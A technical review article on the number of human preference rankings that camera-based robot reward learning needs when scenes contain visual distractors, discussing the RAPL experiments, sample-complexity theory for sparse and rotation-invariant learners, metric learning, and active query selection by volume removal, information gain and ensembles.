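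Between grouping and clutter, RAPL's correlation stayed about the same, while that of direct reward learning fell from 0.38 to 0.26. This is the best published sign that RAPL can tolerate added distractors without a larger budget, but it comes from one budget in one scene. Nobody has published a 25-to-150 curve for clutter, so reaching 65% there might have taken only 50 rankings or all 150.

The cubes are not pure distractors either. The simulated labeler's reward is

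$$r = -\max(g_1, g_2) - s - 0.1\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the distances from the two rectangular blocks to the goal, s is the distance between those blocks, and each m is how far a cube has moved from where it started. Moving one cube by 10 cm costs as much as leaving the farther block 1 cm short of the goal. That is a small penalty, but it makes the position of the cubes a relevant feature. An encoder that ignored the cubes completely would be slightly wrong.

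Colour does not appear in the formula, so it is a true distractor, but the researchers report no test in which the same objects change colour. In the example of good behaviour that they illustrate, the robot grasps a green rectangular block and pushes a red one. If the rectangular blocks were always green and red, a reward that followed green and red objects could do quite well, and the rankings would contain little evidence against it. It would fail only when somebody swapped the colours, as happened to the rewards that Hwang and colleagues tested. The clutter result therefore shows that 150 rankings were enough for a robot to succeed in a colourful scene, but not whether its reward ignored colour.

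### Changing the robot arm

Changing the robot is the closest the RAPL experiments come to a single-change test. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on ranked videos of the Franka arm, then used the reward to train a Kuka arm, which looks different, without collecting new rankings. The arm's appearance doesn't affect the labeler's preferences, so it is a distractor, and direct reward learning seemed to rely on it more than on any other distractor.

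RAPL's policy on the Kuka arm did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other methods stayed close to zero. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but the Kuka arm also moves differently, so the drop doesn't show how much the learned reward still depended on appearance. Even so, passing this test is better evidence that the encoder ignores a distractor than any success rate in the training scene.

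In X-Magical, the encoder was trained on videos of a short stick pushing two blocks, and the resulting reward was then used to train a longer stick. Success rose from about 60% to about 80%, because a longer stick is better at keeping the blocks together. This improvement would be unlikely if the reward only measured how closely the longer stick copied the short one's behaviour.

Rankings may therefore not have to come from the robot that will eventually use them. If two arms do the same job, an owner could try the first arm's encoder on the second before collecting more rankings. However, these results all come from simulation, with a simulated labeler.

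### Twenty rankings on a real robot

Tian and colleagues ran their hardware study on three tasks with a Franka arm. The robot was supposed to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by the edges to avoid crushing them, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

The robot first learned each task from 100 demonstrations, which showed several good and bad ways of doing it. A person then provided 20 rankings of the robot's videos, and the researchers used them to train a reward that produced 200 synthetic rankings. They used the synthetic rankings to adjust the robot's policy directly, with a method that makes preferred actions more likely and needs no further trial and error.

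The researchers tested every policy in 15 random arrangements of the robot and the objects. In each one, the robot generated 100 possible motions, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. The person graded the result as good or bad, and the table gives the share graded good. For the "Human rankings" policy, the researchers labelled 100 rankings by hand and trained the policy on those, without a learned reward.

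| Policy | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward learning | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Human rankings | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| TCC encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MVP encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

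TCC is an encoder that learns to track progress through a task by aligning videos of it. Like R3M and MVP, it uses no preferences. On the chips task, it scored 0.6 against RAPL's 0.7, a difference of one or two trials.

Each task had only 15 trials, so only the cup result is convincing by itself. A score of 0.8 means 12 good results out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 93%. For RAPL, the range is about 25% to 75% on fork and 42% to 89% on chips. If adjusting the policy made no difference, a change as large as the one on cup, in either direction, would still turn up in about 0.3% of experiments. For fork and chips, the figure is between 13% and 27%, depending on how the published scores were rounded.

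Across the three tasks combined, 12 of 45 trials were good before adjustment. With RAPL and 20 rankings, about 30 were good, far more than chance would explain. Direct reward learning with the same 20 rankings got about 12, no improvement on average, and with 60 rankings it got about 22 or 23. RAPL did 17 percentage points better than that with a third of the rankings, but the uncertainty is about 20 points either way, so the true difference could be zero.

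### What "5x less" compares

The 2024 paper's main claim is that RAPL needs only a fifth of the human preference data, 20 rankings per task instead of the 100 that the researchers labelled by hand. The average score was about 0.67 for both, but with 45 trials each, the true difference could be almost 0.2 in either direction.

The claim doesn't mean that RAPL removes distractors with a fifth of the feedback, or that it needs a fifth as much as direct reward learning. The researchers also didn't look for the smallest number of hand-labelled rankings that would work. If 50 had done as well as 100, the saving would have been 2.5 times instead of five. The RAPL policy also trained on 200 rankings, twice as many as the policy it matched, although a program produced them.

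The saving in time is still worth having. At 2.4 minutes per ranking, 20 rankings take about 48 minutes and 100 take four hours.

The hardware study is a limited guide to how many rankings a robot needs, for two reasons. First, the robot could already do each task in several ways, so the rankings only had to make a good way more likely than a bad one. Second, the 15 test arrangements varied the positions of the robot and the objects, but the researchers don't report testing with a different cup, tablecloth or lighting. Twenty rankings were enough to improve behaviour in a familiar scene, but the study gives no evidence on whether the encoder had stopped using the background.

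### What the ranking counts leave out

A builder who copies one of these budgets also needs the other inputs behind it. Some are easy to overlook.

RAPL needed ten expert videos for each simulated task. An owner who can already drive the arm well may be able to record ten mug deliveries in less time than it takes to give 25 rankings. RAPL in this form doesn't work for a task that nobody can demonstrate.

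In simulation, Tian and colleagues also used the true reward to choose videos whose rewards were spread about evenly from low to high. An owner who doesn't know the true reward can't do this, and a poor set of videos makes each ranking less useful. Suppose, for simplicity, that every video is either good or bad. When half are good, 75% of random triplets contain both kinds, but this falls to 14% when only 5% are good, as might happen early in training. The owner would then need about 790 rankings to get as many mixed triplets as 150 rankings provide in the balanced set.

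The hardware study did no such balancing, but the robot was already producing a fair number of good runs. If 20% to 40% of the videos were good, which would match the scores before adjustment, 10 to 14 of the 20 rankings would have included both good and bad videos.

The policies in simulation also had the advantage of receiving the exact positions of the robot and the objects, while only the reward depended on images. This was sensible for comparing rewards, because it kept the policy's own vision from affecting the result. But a policy that acts from camera images can learn to rely on a distractor even when the reward is correct, and the success rates from simulation don't include that risk.

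The simulated labeler also always ranked according to the true reward, while real people make mistakes. The hardware study used human answers, but it refers throughout to a single end-user and doesn't report how many people took part.

### Budgets in later systems

No one appears to have independently replicated RAPL's learning curve. Several groups have since reported how much feedback they used to teach robots preferences from images, but they count different things.

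*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the fewest comparisons, ten, all answered by a simulated labeler. Its method, VOTP, uses those ten to label 10,000 or 50,000 more pairs of videos automatically.

VOTP uses a large network trained on videos of human activity to measure how similar videos are, and doesn't train this encoder any further. Suppose the labeler preferred video A to video B. For a new pair, C and D, VOTP uses optimal transport to calculate how strongly each new video matches each old one. If C matches A and D matches B, it labels C as the better video. With match strengths of 0.4 for those two pairings and 0.1 for the other two, C's score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. VOTP rescales this to 0.6, where 1 is the strongest possible preference, and trains the reward only on pairs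 whose score passes a threshold.

Luu and colleagues report that VOTP is robust to visual distractors, which they expect because the network's training videos covered many backgrounds and lighting conditions. The method depends on the encoder being robust to the particular distractor in the task. If A was an upright blue mug and B a tilted red one, an encoder that responds mostly to colour will match a tilted blue mug to A and an upright red one to B. The automatic labels for this pair and all similar pairs will then be wrong. Ten answers can't correct this because they don't change the encoder. VOTP can therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed when the encoder already ignores the distractor, which the owner can check by recolouring a few mugs before collecting any answers.

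Other systems use demonstrations instead of rankings. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) adapted robots to different ways of folding clothes. The robot had already learned from 100 demonstrations, and each preferred way of folding took another 60 of the right fold and 60 of a wrong one. The wrong folds can come from existing recordings, so the number of new demonstrations may be closer to 60. In 20 of those 60, the robot tried the task itself and a person took over. Giving a demonstration takes a different kind of effort from watching three videos.

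Among recent studies with real people, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected the most feedback. Annotators compared pairs of complete robot runs on several criteria they chose themselves, such as speed or carefulness. For a task in which a robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula, they compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, or about five per pair. Each answer took about half as long as an ordinary comparison, because annotators could give several answers from one viewing. If that ratio holds for the toast task, the answers took as much time as roughly 740 ordinary comparisons.

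The resulting policies beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points across four real tasks, with 20 test runs per method on each task. The researchers attribute this to clearer answers, since people find it hard to say which run is better overall when one handles the toast unhygienically with the gripper's fingers and the other uses the spatula but drops it. In simulation, they also gave the ordinary method more comparisons, so that the methods were matched on individual answers instead of pairs. Its success rate at arranging objects rose from 73% to 79%, a change within the uncertainty of the two figures.

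## How the number of comparisons grows with the number of distractors

Camera images usually contain other distractors besides mug colour, such as the tablecloth, the lighting, the dishes in the background and the robot's own arm. If removing one distractor takes 60 comparisons, removing ten might take 600 or only a few more than 60. Mathematical results support both possibilities, under different assumptions about how the learner, the program that fits the reward, uses the numbers in the representation.

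### Ruling out distractors one at a time

In the simplest case, the learner considers only rewards that depend on a single feature, such as "more upright is better" or "bluer is better", and drops a feature as soon as one answer contradicts it. The owner never makes a mistake, so uprightness is never dropped. If blueness agrees with the owner's answer in a share q of random pairs, the probability that it remains after n comparisons is qⁿ.

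With p distractors of this kind, the chance that at least one survives is no more than p × qⁿ. To keep that chance at or below a limit d, the owner needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(p/d)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

The table gives the number of comparisons for d = 0.05, a 5% chance of missing a distractor.

| Distractors | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 | 104 | 528 |
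| 100 | 11 | 35 | 149 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 45 | 194 | 986 |

The numbers 59 and 299 also appeared as counts of single-change tests, because the calculation is the same. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no number of comparisons is enough.

In each column, removing 1,000 distractors takes only about three times as many comparisons as removing one. The number grows slowly because each comparison removes a fixed share of the remaining distractors. At q = 0.5, an average of 500 of the 1,000 distractors remain after one comparison, 250 after two and about one after ten. The last few comparisons are there in case some distractors survive longer than average by chance.

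How closely a distractor follows the preference matters much more than how many distractors there are. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 12. A scene with 999 distractors at q = 0.5 and one at q = 0.95 needs 59 comparisons, the same number as a scene with only the q = 0.95 distractor. An owner estimating the number of comparisons needed this way should therefore look for the distractor that most often goes along with good behaviour, and needn't count the rest very carefully.

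At q = 0.95, a set of 59 comparisons contains an average of about three conflict pairs per distractor, and a set of 194 contains about ten. This learner needs only one conflict pair to drop a distractor. It needs the other comparisons only because conflict pairs turn up at random.

Ties change the numbers a little. If half of all mugs are blue and half red, and colour varies independently of the preference, a quarter of all pairs contradict "bluer is better". Half the pairs have two mugs of the same colour and so can't contradict it. This makes q 0.75, and ruling out one distractor takes 11 comparisons. Ruling out "redder is better" as well raises that to 13. Ruling out both directions for 1,000 such distractors takes 37.

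The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but many of the 780 pairs that 40 videos provide share a video. Collecting 194 independent comparisons takes 388 videos. People make mistakes too, so a learner that drops a feature after one contradiction would sometimes drop uprightness.

### Learners that combine features

The least realistic assumption is that the learner picks a single feature. Real rewards combine several features, and a combination of distractors can match the answers even when no single distractor does.

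Suppose the true reward depends on three features out of 1,000, with weights of equal size, each positive or negative. There are about 1.3 billion rewards of this form. Replacing p with that number in the formula shows that 468 comparisons would rule out every rival that disagrees with the owner in at least 5% of pairs. This is more than twice the 194 comparisons in the table, but far fewer than one per feature.

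The result changes if the learner can give each number any weight. Suppose 500 of ResNet-18's 512 numbers carry only distractors, and the learner fits a weighted sum of those 500 to 150 comparisons. To match every answer, it has to satisfy 150 equations with 500 unknown weights. Unless some of the compared pairs duplicate one another, this is always possible, even if the owner answered by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the reward uses the right features. The learner needs either many more comparisons than weights or something that keeps most of the weights at zero.

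A penalty on large weights can supply such a reason. Ng (2004) compared two such penalties in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, using logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum of inputs. The Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the inputs are the differences between two videos' features, so these results also apply to comparisons.

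The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. If two features predict the answers equally well, an L2 learner spreads weight over both, because weights of 1 and 1 have an L2 penalty of 2, while weights of 2 and 0 have a penalty of 4. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce it, and in practice an L1 learner sets many weights to exactly zero.

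Ng proved that with the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. The proof assumes that a few features with weights of limited size are enough to predict well, and that part of the data is used to choose the strength of the penalty. The number of examples needed still grows faster than logarithmically with the number of relevant features and with the required accuracy.

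His second theorem is about rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are rotated. Such a rotation might spread uprightness, which had its own number, over all 512. A rotation-invariant learner does equally well before and after, so it can't benefit from uprightness having its own number. He proves that for every such learner there is a problem, with one relevant feature and no label errors, on which the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. L2-penalised logistic regression is rotation-invariant, and so are neural networks whose starting weights are random with no preferred direction.

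In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant feature among 1,000, the L1 learner's error stayed very low, while the L2 learner's error approached the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern was similar with three relevant features and with 200 examples.

However, the L1 penalty does not guarantee that the learner keeps the right feature. In the earlier mug example, the upright mug was always blue, and the colour number differed three times as much between the videos as the uprightness number. To put the preferred video two points ahead, the learner could use a weight of 2 on uprightness or 2/3 on colour. The colour weight has the smaller L1 penalty, so the L1 learner would ignore uprightness. The L2 learner would still get a tenth of the two points from uprightness. Ng's theorem allows this because it concerns predictions for new examples drawn in the same way as the training ones,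 and colour predicts those perfectly. The theorem's guarantee therefore has the same weaknesses as a test of held-out accuracy.

### Rates for comparisons

More recent theory deals with comparisons directly and gives the growth more exactly. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that the representation is a fixed list of m numbers, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference between the two options in each training pair. If any of the m numbers may matter, the smallest error that a method can guarantee after n comparisons is proportional to

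$$\frac{m}{n}$$

If only k of them matter, it is proportional to

$$\frac{k \ln(m/k)}{n}$$

Suppose three numbers in the representation matter, and its size grows from 32 numbers, as in RAPL's output, to the 512 that ResNet-18 produces. To keep the error the same, the first rate requires 16 times as many comparisons and the second about 2.2 times as many. The rates give only ratios because they leave out constant factors that depend on the size of the features and the randomness of the answers. Estimating the actual number of comparisons requires a measured count from a similar scene.

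Reaching the second rate exactly would require trying every possible set of relevant numbers, and there are 22 million ways to choose three numbers out of 512. The L1 penalty avoids this search and comes close to the same rate if, roughly, the relevant numbers don't vary so closely with other numbers that their effects cancel. Mugs that are blue whenever they are upright violate this condition. When the condition doesn't hold, Yao and colleagues prove only a slower rate, at which halving the error can take four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

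Their error measure also misses some distractors. If uprightness and blueness always differ together in the training pairs, a reward for blue mugs can have zero error. The lower limit on the error similarly depends on how many independent ways the compared videos differ, not on how many distractors are listed. A tablecloth that never changes therefore doesn't increase the number of comparisons needed, even though the answers can't teach the encoder to ignore it.

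Ruling out a distractor as the whole explanation of the answers takes few comparisons, but getting its weight close to zero can take a great many, which the elimination formula leaves out. The rates above are for squared error, so the typical error in a weight shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If chance has left a weight of 0.1 on joint speed, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many comparisons. A robot that can move its joints very fast may exploit even the smaller weight.

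### Similarity answers and learned distances

RAPL learns a distance between videos, so its problem is closer to metric learning, which fits a distance to answers such as "A is more like B than like C". *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) notes that a comparison of B and C can be treated the same way if the person's ideal takes the place of A.

Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, studied how many such answers a learner needs. They describe each item with m numbers and assume that the distance people have in mind depends on only r combinations of them. For example, one combination could be "tilt" and another "distance from the edge", each calculated from many of the m numbers. If the items vary equally in every direction, the required number of answers grows roughly as r × m, so with r fixed, doubling m roughly doubles the feedback needed.

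They also measured the growth in a simulation, using 200 items made of random numbers. They fixed the number of relevant directions, r, at 10 and raised the number of features, m, from 10 to 100, so the number of distractor directions rose from 0 to 90. The number of answers needed to bring the prediction loss to within 10% of the true distance's loss grew linearly. But the features did not come from images, and a program gave the answers.

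Applied literally, the r × m rule gives 32 × 512 = 16,384, about a hundred times the 150 rankings that RAPL used. But the rule leaves out constant factors, and good behaviour doesn't require an accurate distance for every possible pair of videos. The assumption that the items vary equally in every direction is probably wrong too. If the 512 numbers vary in only 20 independent directions across the robot's videos, 20 replaces 512 in the rule. With three relevant combinations, r × m is then 60 instead of 1,536.

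Jain and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the problem is about as hard when only a few of the original numbers matter as when the relevant combinations involve all of them. The proof doesn't rule out logarithmic growth when three features matter among hundreds, because it uses a case in which a quarter of the numbers matter. If the number of relevant features, k, grows in proportion to the total, m, then even the sparse rate k ln(m/k) grows in proportion to m. In their simulations, a penalty designed for few relevant features did better than the general one when few features mattered, but only by a constant factor.

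If there are no features to start from, the amount of feedback needed depends on the number of videos instead. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, studied how to place N objects in a space of r dimensions using answers to questions about which of two objects is closer to a third. They proved that getting every such question right requires a number of answers that grows at least as fast as r × N × ln N, and that randomly chosen questions would have to include almost all the possible ones, of which there are 29,640 for 40 videos. Getting every question right is a much stricter requirement than the one in the metric-learning results, which allow some wrong predictions. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, extend the problem to human answers that are sometimes wrong.

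A pre-trained encoder avoids many of these comparisons because it gives every new video a position without human input. The reduction is large when videos differ in only a few ways. If a person ranks 40 videos by closeness to an ideal, and the videos differ in three known dimensions, the formulas in Jamieson and Nowak give about 72 million possible orders. Identifying one of these takes about 26 bits, compared with 159 bits for an arbitrary order of 40 videos. In a companion paper, Jamieson and Nowak show that one can find such an order with only slightly more than r × ln N well-chosen comparisons. However, each distractor that the encoder records adds a dimension, and the required information grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions as long as there are far fewer dimensions than videos.

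### Which case a pre-trained encoder resembles

The number of comparisons grows logarithmically only if each relevant feature has its own number, or shares it with few others. ResNet-18's training doesn't ensure this. One of its 512 numbers may respond to a blue surface, a curved edge and a shadow, and mug tilt may affect dozens of them. If so, a reward for upright mugs needs dozens of non-zero weights, which reduces the advantage of a learner that prefers few.

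A new layer trained on top of a frozen encoder comes closer to the linear case. It satisfies the condition in Ng's second theorem if its weights start at random with no preferred direction and ordinary gradient descent adjusts them. Optimisers that scale each weight separately, such as Adam, break the condition, but this alone doesn't make the number of comparisons grow only logarithmically.

The linear theorem describes a worst case, though, and the encoder's outputs may be easier to learn from. Ng remarks that some rotation-invariant methods work well even with an unlimited number of inputs, provided that the gap between the two classes is large compared with the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant inputs make learning harder by increasing that spread. A distractor therefore adds little to the feedback needed if it barely changes the encoder's output, but a lot if it changes the output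 more than the mug's tilt does. Pre-training can help by making object positions a large part of the output, or hurt by doing the same for tablecloths.

Neither Ng's linear lower limit nor Yao and colleagues' theory covers retraining the whole encoder. The encoder's weights start from values that already favour certain patterns, so Ng's condition doesn't hold, and Yao and colleagues assume a fixed representation. They did test full retraining on language models, using people's preferences between pairs of written responses, and found that an L1 penalty on the last layer improved accuracy by 0.9%.

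The same penalty had a larger effect when Yao and colleagues froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final layer on the 2,048 numbers it produces for each response. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. About 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) were nonzero with 800 comparisons, and 7.5% (about 154) were nonzero with 3,200. The researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew, which accounts for part of this increase.

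These results suggest that human preferences between texts involve a minority of the model's numbers, but many more than the handful of features a person might name. If a visual encoder behaves similarly, the number of comparisons would grow at a rate between those of the two cases. This is a guess, because the study used only text. In the simulations where sparsity made a dramatic difference, only one to three features were relevant, and each had its own number.

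For a frozen encoder with a new layer, the most cautious assumption is that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of independent directions in which the encoder's output varies. An owner can estimate the number of directions without collecting any comparisons, by running the encoder on the feedback videos and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. If 20 directions account for nearly all the variation in a plain scene and 30 do in a cluttered one, 100 comparisons would become 150, even if the clutter included hundreds of new objects. This is only a rough guide, because those 30 directions may not include a relevant feature that changes the output only slightly.

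### Removing distractors from a simulated robot's inputs

Tien and colleagues tested how the number of distractors affects a robot's behaviour by removing distractors from the reward network's inputs. In Reacher, the task with the spinning arm, the network normally receives 13 numbers. Five are relevant: three for the fingertip's position relative to the target and two for the force applied at the joints. The other eight are distractors that describe the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates.

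With 7,140 comparisons, performance fell almost linearly as more distractors were left in the input. Removing all eight improved performance drastically, but improved accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly.

The result did not hold for every task. In Feeding, 21 of the inputs are distractors, but removing them didn't appear to help, because the main error involved a relevant feature. In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed to scratch after the researchers removed the distractors. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. Removing distractors therefore has little effect when the learner can't work out the relevant feature from its inputs.

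The Reacher experiment measured how performance changes with the number of distractors at a fixed number of comparisons, so its straight line doesn't show that the required number of comparisons also grows linearly. Three invented rules show why this difference matters, because each gives the same straight line at 7,140 comparisons.

| Loss in performance | What doubling the distractors requires |
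|---|---|
| Proportional to distractors divided by comparisons | Twice as many comparisons |
| Proportional to distractors, but halved by every further 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 more comparisons |
| Proportional to distractors, whatever the number of comparisons | No number is enough |

To tell these rules apart, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment with several different numbers of comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested two dataset sizes, but only with all the distractors present or all of them absent.

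The distractors in Reacher also differ in their effects. The two joint speeds caused the spinning, so removing them may have helped much more than removing the target's coordinates. The almost straight line could therefore depend on the order in which the researchers removed the features as well as on how many they removed.

Reacher also tests the elimination formula. The 7,140 comparisons came from 120 recorded runs, which provide 60 pairs with no run in common. Even 60 independent comparisons should be enough to rule out eight distractors that each agree with the preference in up to about 92% of pairs. Joint speed was only weakly correlated with the true reward, so the comparisons should have ruled it out. They probably did rule it out as a complete explanation of the answers, but the network could keep a small weight on speed while relying mainly on relevant features. That weight was enough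 to produce the spinning, so the formula is best read as giving a minimum number of random comparisons, which may not be enough in practice.

### What a direct measurement would need

None of the robot experiments described here shows how many more answers a camera-based robot needs when its scene contains more distractors. RAPL's learning curve comes from a single plain scene. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, but with only one distractor, the colour of the cubes. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) varied the number of relevant features from two to four to six, but not the number of distractors.

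A suitable experiment would use simulated scenes with 1, 4, 16 and 64 distractors. For each scene, researchers would train the reward with several different numbers of comparisons and find the smallest number at which it passes the single-change test for every distractor. All the distractors would have to agree with the preference equally often, because one that follows it closely could raise the number of comparisons needed more than dozens of others. They should also change the encoder's output by similar amounts. Researchers would need to repeat the training at each number of comparisons with several independent sets of videos, because when there are few comparisons, the result depends heavily on which conflict pairs occur.

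If every distractor agrees with the preference in 95% of pairs, the elimination formula gives 59 comparisons for one distractor, 86 for four, 113 for 16 and 140 for 64. If the number of comparisons instead grew in proportion to the number of distractors, it would rise from the same 59 to about 3,800 for 64. The gap is wide enough that even a rough experiment could show which prediction is closer, and a simulated labeler could supply that many answers without human effort.

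## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The elimination formula assumes that the program draws its pairs at random, as Tian and colleagues did with RAPL's triplets. Random drawing wastes answers when a distractor such as colour almost always agrees with the preference, because few of the pairs are then conflict pairs. Active query selection, which chooses the next question by how much its answer should teach the robot, can save the most answers in this case, provided the videos contain some conflict pairs. Tian and colleagues left it to future work.

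### Scoring a pair before asking about it

Suppose the program has two hypotheses left and considers them equally likely. Either the owner wants the mug far from the table edge, or the owner wants the mug to be blue. Video A shows a red mug far from the edge, and video B shows a blue mug close to it. The first hypothesis predicts that the owner picks A and the second predicts B, so an error-free answer identifies the correct one and yields one bit of information. If the mug far from the edge is also the blue one, both hypotheses predict the same choice and the program learns nothing from the answer.

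With many hypotheses, the program needs a score for each pair. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal, which scores a pair by how much of the remaining probability its answer would remove. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, follow that work and count whichever of the two answers removes less. For two videos, their rule is equivalent to

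$$V = \min(\bar{P},\; 1 - \bar{P})$$

where P̄ is the chance that the person picks A, averaged over the hypotheses according to their current probabilities. A score of 0.5 means that either answer removes half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that this score has a serious flaw. If both videos are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a 50% chance, so P̄ is 0.5 and the pair gets the highest possible score. They recommend mutual information, also called information gain, which for two videos is

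$$I = H(\bar{P}) - \text{average of } H(P_h)$$

where P_h is the chance of picking A under hypothesis h, and H(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits, equal to 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which the program would have even if it knew the right hypothesis. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

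The table gives both scores for the two-hypothesis example.

| Pair | Chance of A if the edge matters | Chance of A if colour matters | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict pair, no errors | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Both hypotheses favour A, no errors | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Same video twice | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conflict pair, reward difference of 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |

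The last row uses the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, in which the owner sometimes picks the worse video. One answer for A raises the probability of the edge hypothesis from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. Conflict pairs are still the best questions when people make mistakes, but a program should ask about more than one.

Both rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning further ahead. Bıyık and Sadigh cite a proof that greedy volume removal, given about three times as many questions, removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy. The proof doesn't guarantee that the questions are informative, because showing the same video twice also maximises the volume removed.

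### Informative questions that people can answer

Identical videos are an extreme case of a more common problem, where the two options are too similar for a person to compare. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. An accurate answer would be very informative, but the speeds are too close for anyone to give one. Information gain avoids such pairs because the second term of its formula subtracts the person's uncertainty about their answer.

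The researchers compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated rewards and simulated answers. Information gain learned the reward faster in all four. The simulated labelers also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. This is much better evidence that volume removal picks hard questions than that information gain picks unusually easy ones.

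They then tested the rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The reward in these experiments was a weighted sum of a few features that the researchers had written by hand, so the program had a well-defined set of hypotheses to consider. An image encoder outputs hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and the right hypothesis may not be expressible in terms of them.

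### Disagreement among reward models

Neural network rewards have too many weights for the program to list every hypothesis. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of reward models that the program fits to the same answers from different random starting points. It then asks about the pair on which they disagree most. One measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions,

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(P_m - \bar{P})^2$$

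where M is the number of models and P_m is the chance that model m gives to A. If half of the models are certain of A and half are certain of B, D is 0.25, its highest value. If all of them give the same chance, D is zero. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use an ensemble of neural networks in this spirit. Their robot generates motions for the person to rank so that the ranking reduces its uncertainty about the reward, and it needs no hand-written features.

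An ensemble can only find distractors on which its members differ. In the earlier example of upright blue mugs and tilted red ones, the fitted reward gave an upright red mug a 17% chance of being preferred to a tilted blue one, instead of 88%. Five models that all start near zero and use the same encoder will all give about 17%. Their disagreement is close to zero on the pair that would expose the error, so the program won't select that pair for feedback.

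In this simple example, larger and more varied starting weights would help. The answers determine only one combination of the two weights, and training leaves the rest of each model's starting point unchanged, so the models would still disagree about conflict pairs. But if the encoder's output contains no information about the mug's distance from the edge, the models can't disagree about that distance whatever their starting weights, and only changing the encoder can fix this.

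In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ensemble rules with a version of information gain that samples many possible rewards from a probability distribution. All the active methods did similarly well in two simulated tasks, and the sampled version had the lowest prediction error. The researchers suggest that the ensemble members may have been too alike, because the simulated people's simple rewards led different networks to similar solutions, but they didn't test this.

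### Asking several questions at a time

Choosing each question separately can keep people waiting. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations, it took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Choosing ten questions at once cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds. The comparison favours batches somewhat, because the batch versions chose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time version searched for new motions every time. Forty recorded videos provide only 780 pairs, which take little time to score, but an owner who retrains the encoder between questions would still have a reason to use batches.

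The difficulty with a batch is that the ten highest-scoring pairs may all ask the same thing. If the program is most unsure about mug colour, it may choose ten pairs with a red mug far from the edge and a blue one near it, and after two or three answers the others add little. Bıyık and Sadigh tested four ways to choose a batch:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring pairs.
- Medoid selection sorts the high-scoring pairs into ten groups and takes the most central pair from each.
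- Boundary medoid selection does the same with only the most extreme pairs, which tend to lie further apart.
- Successive elimination starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two most alike and drops the one with the lower score, then repeats this until ten are left.

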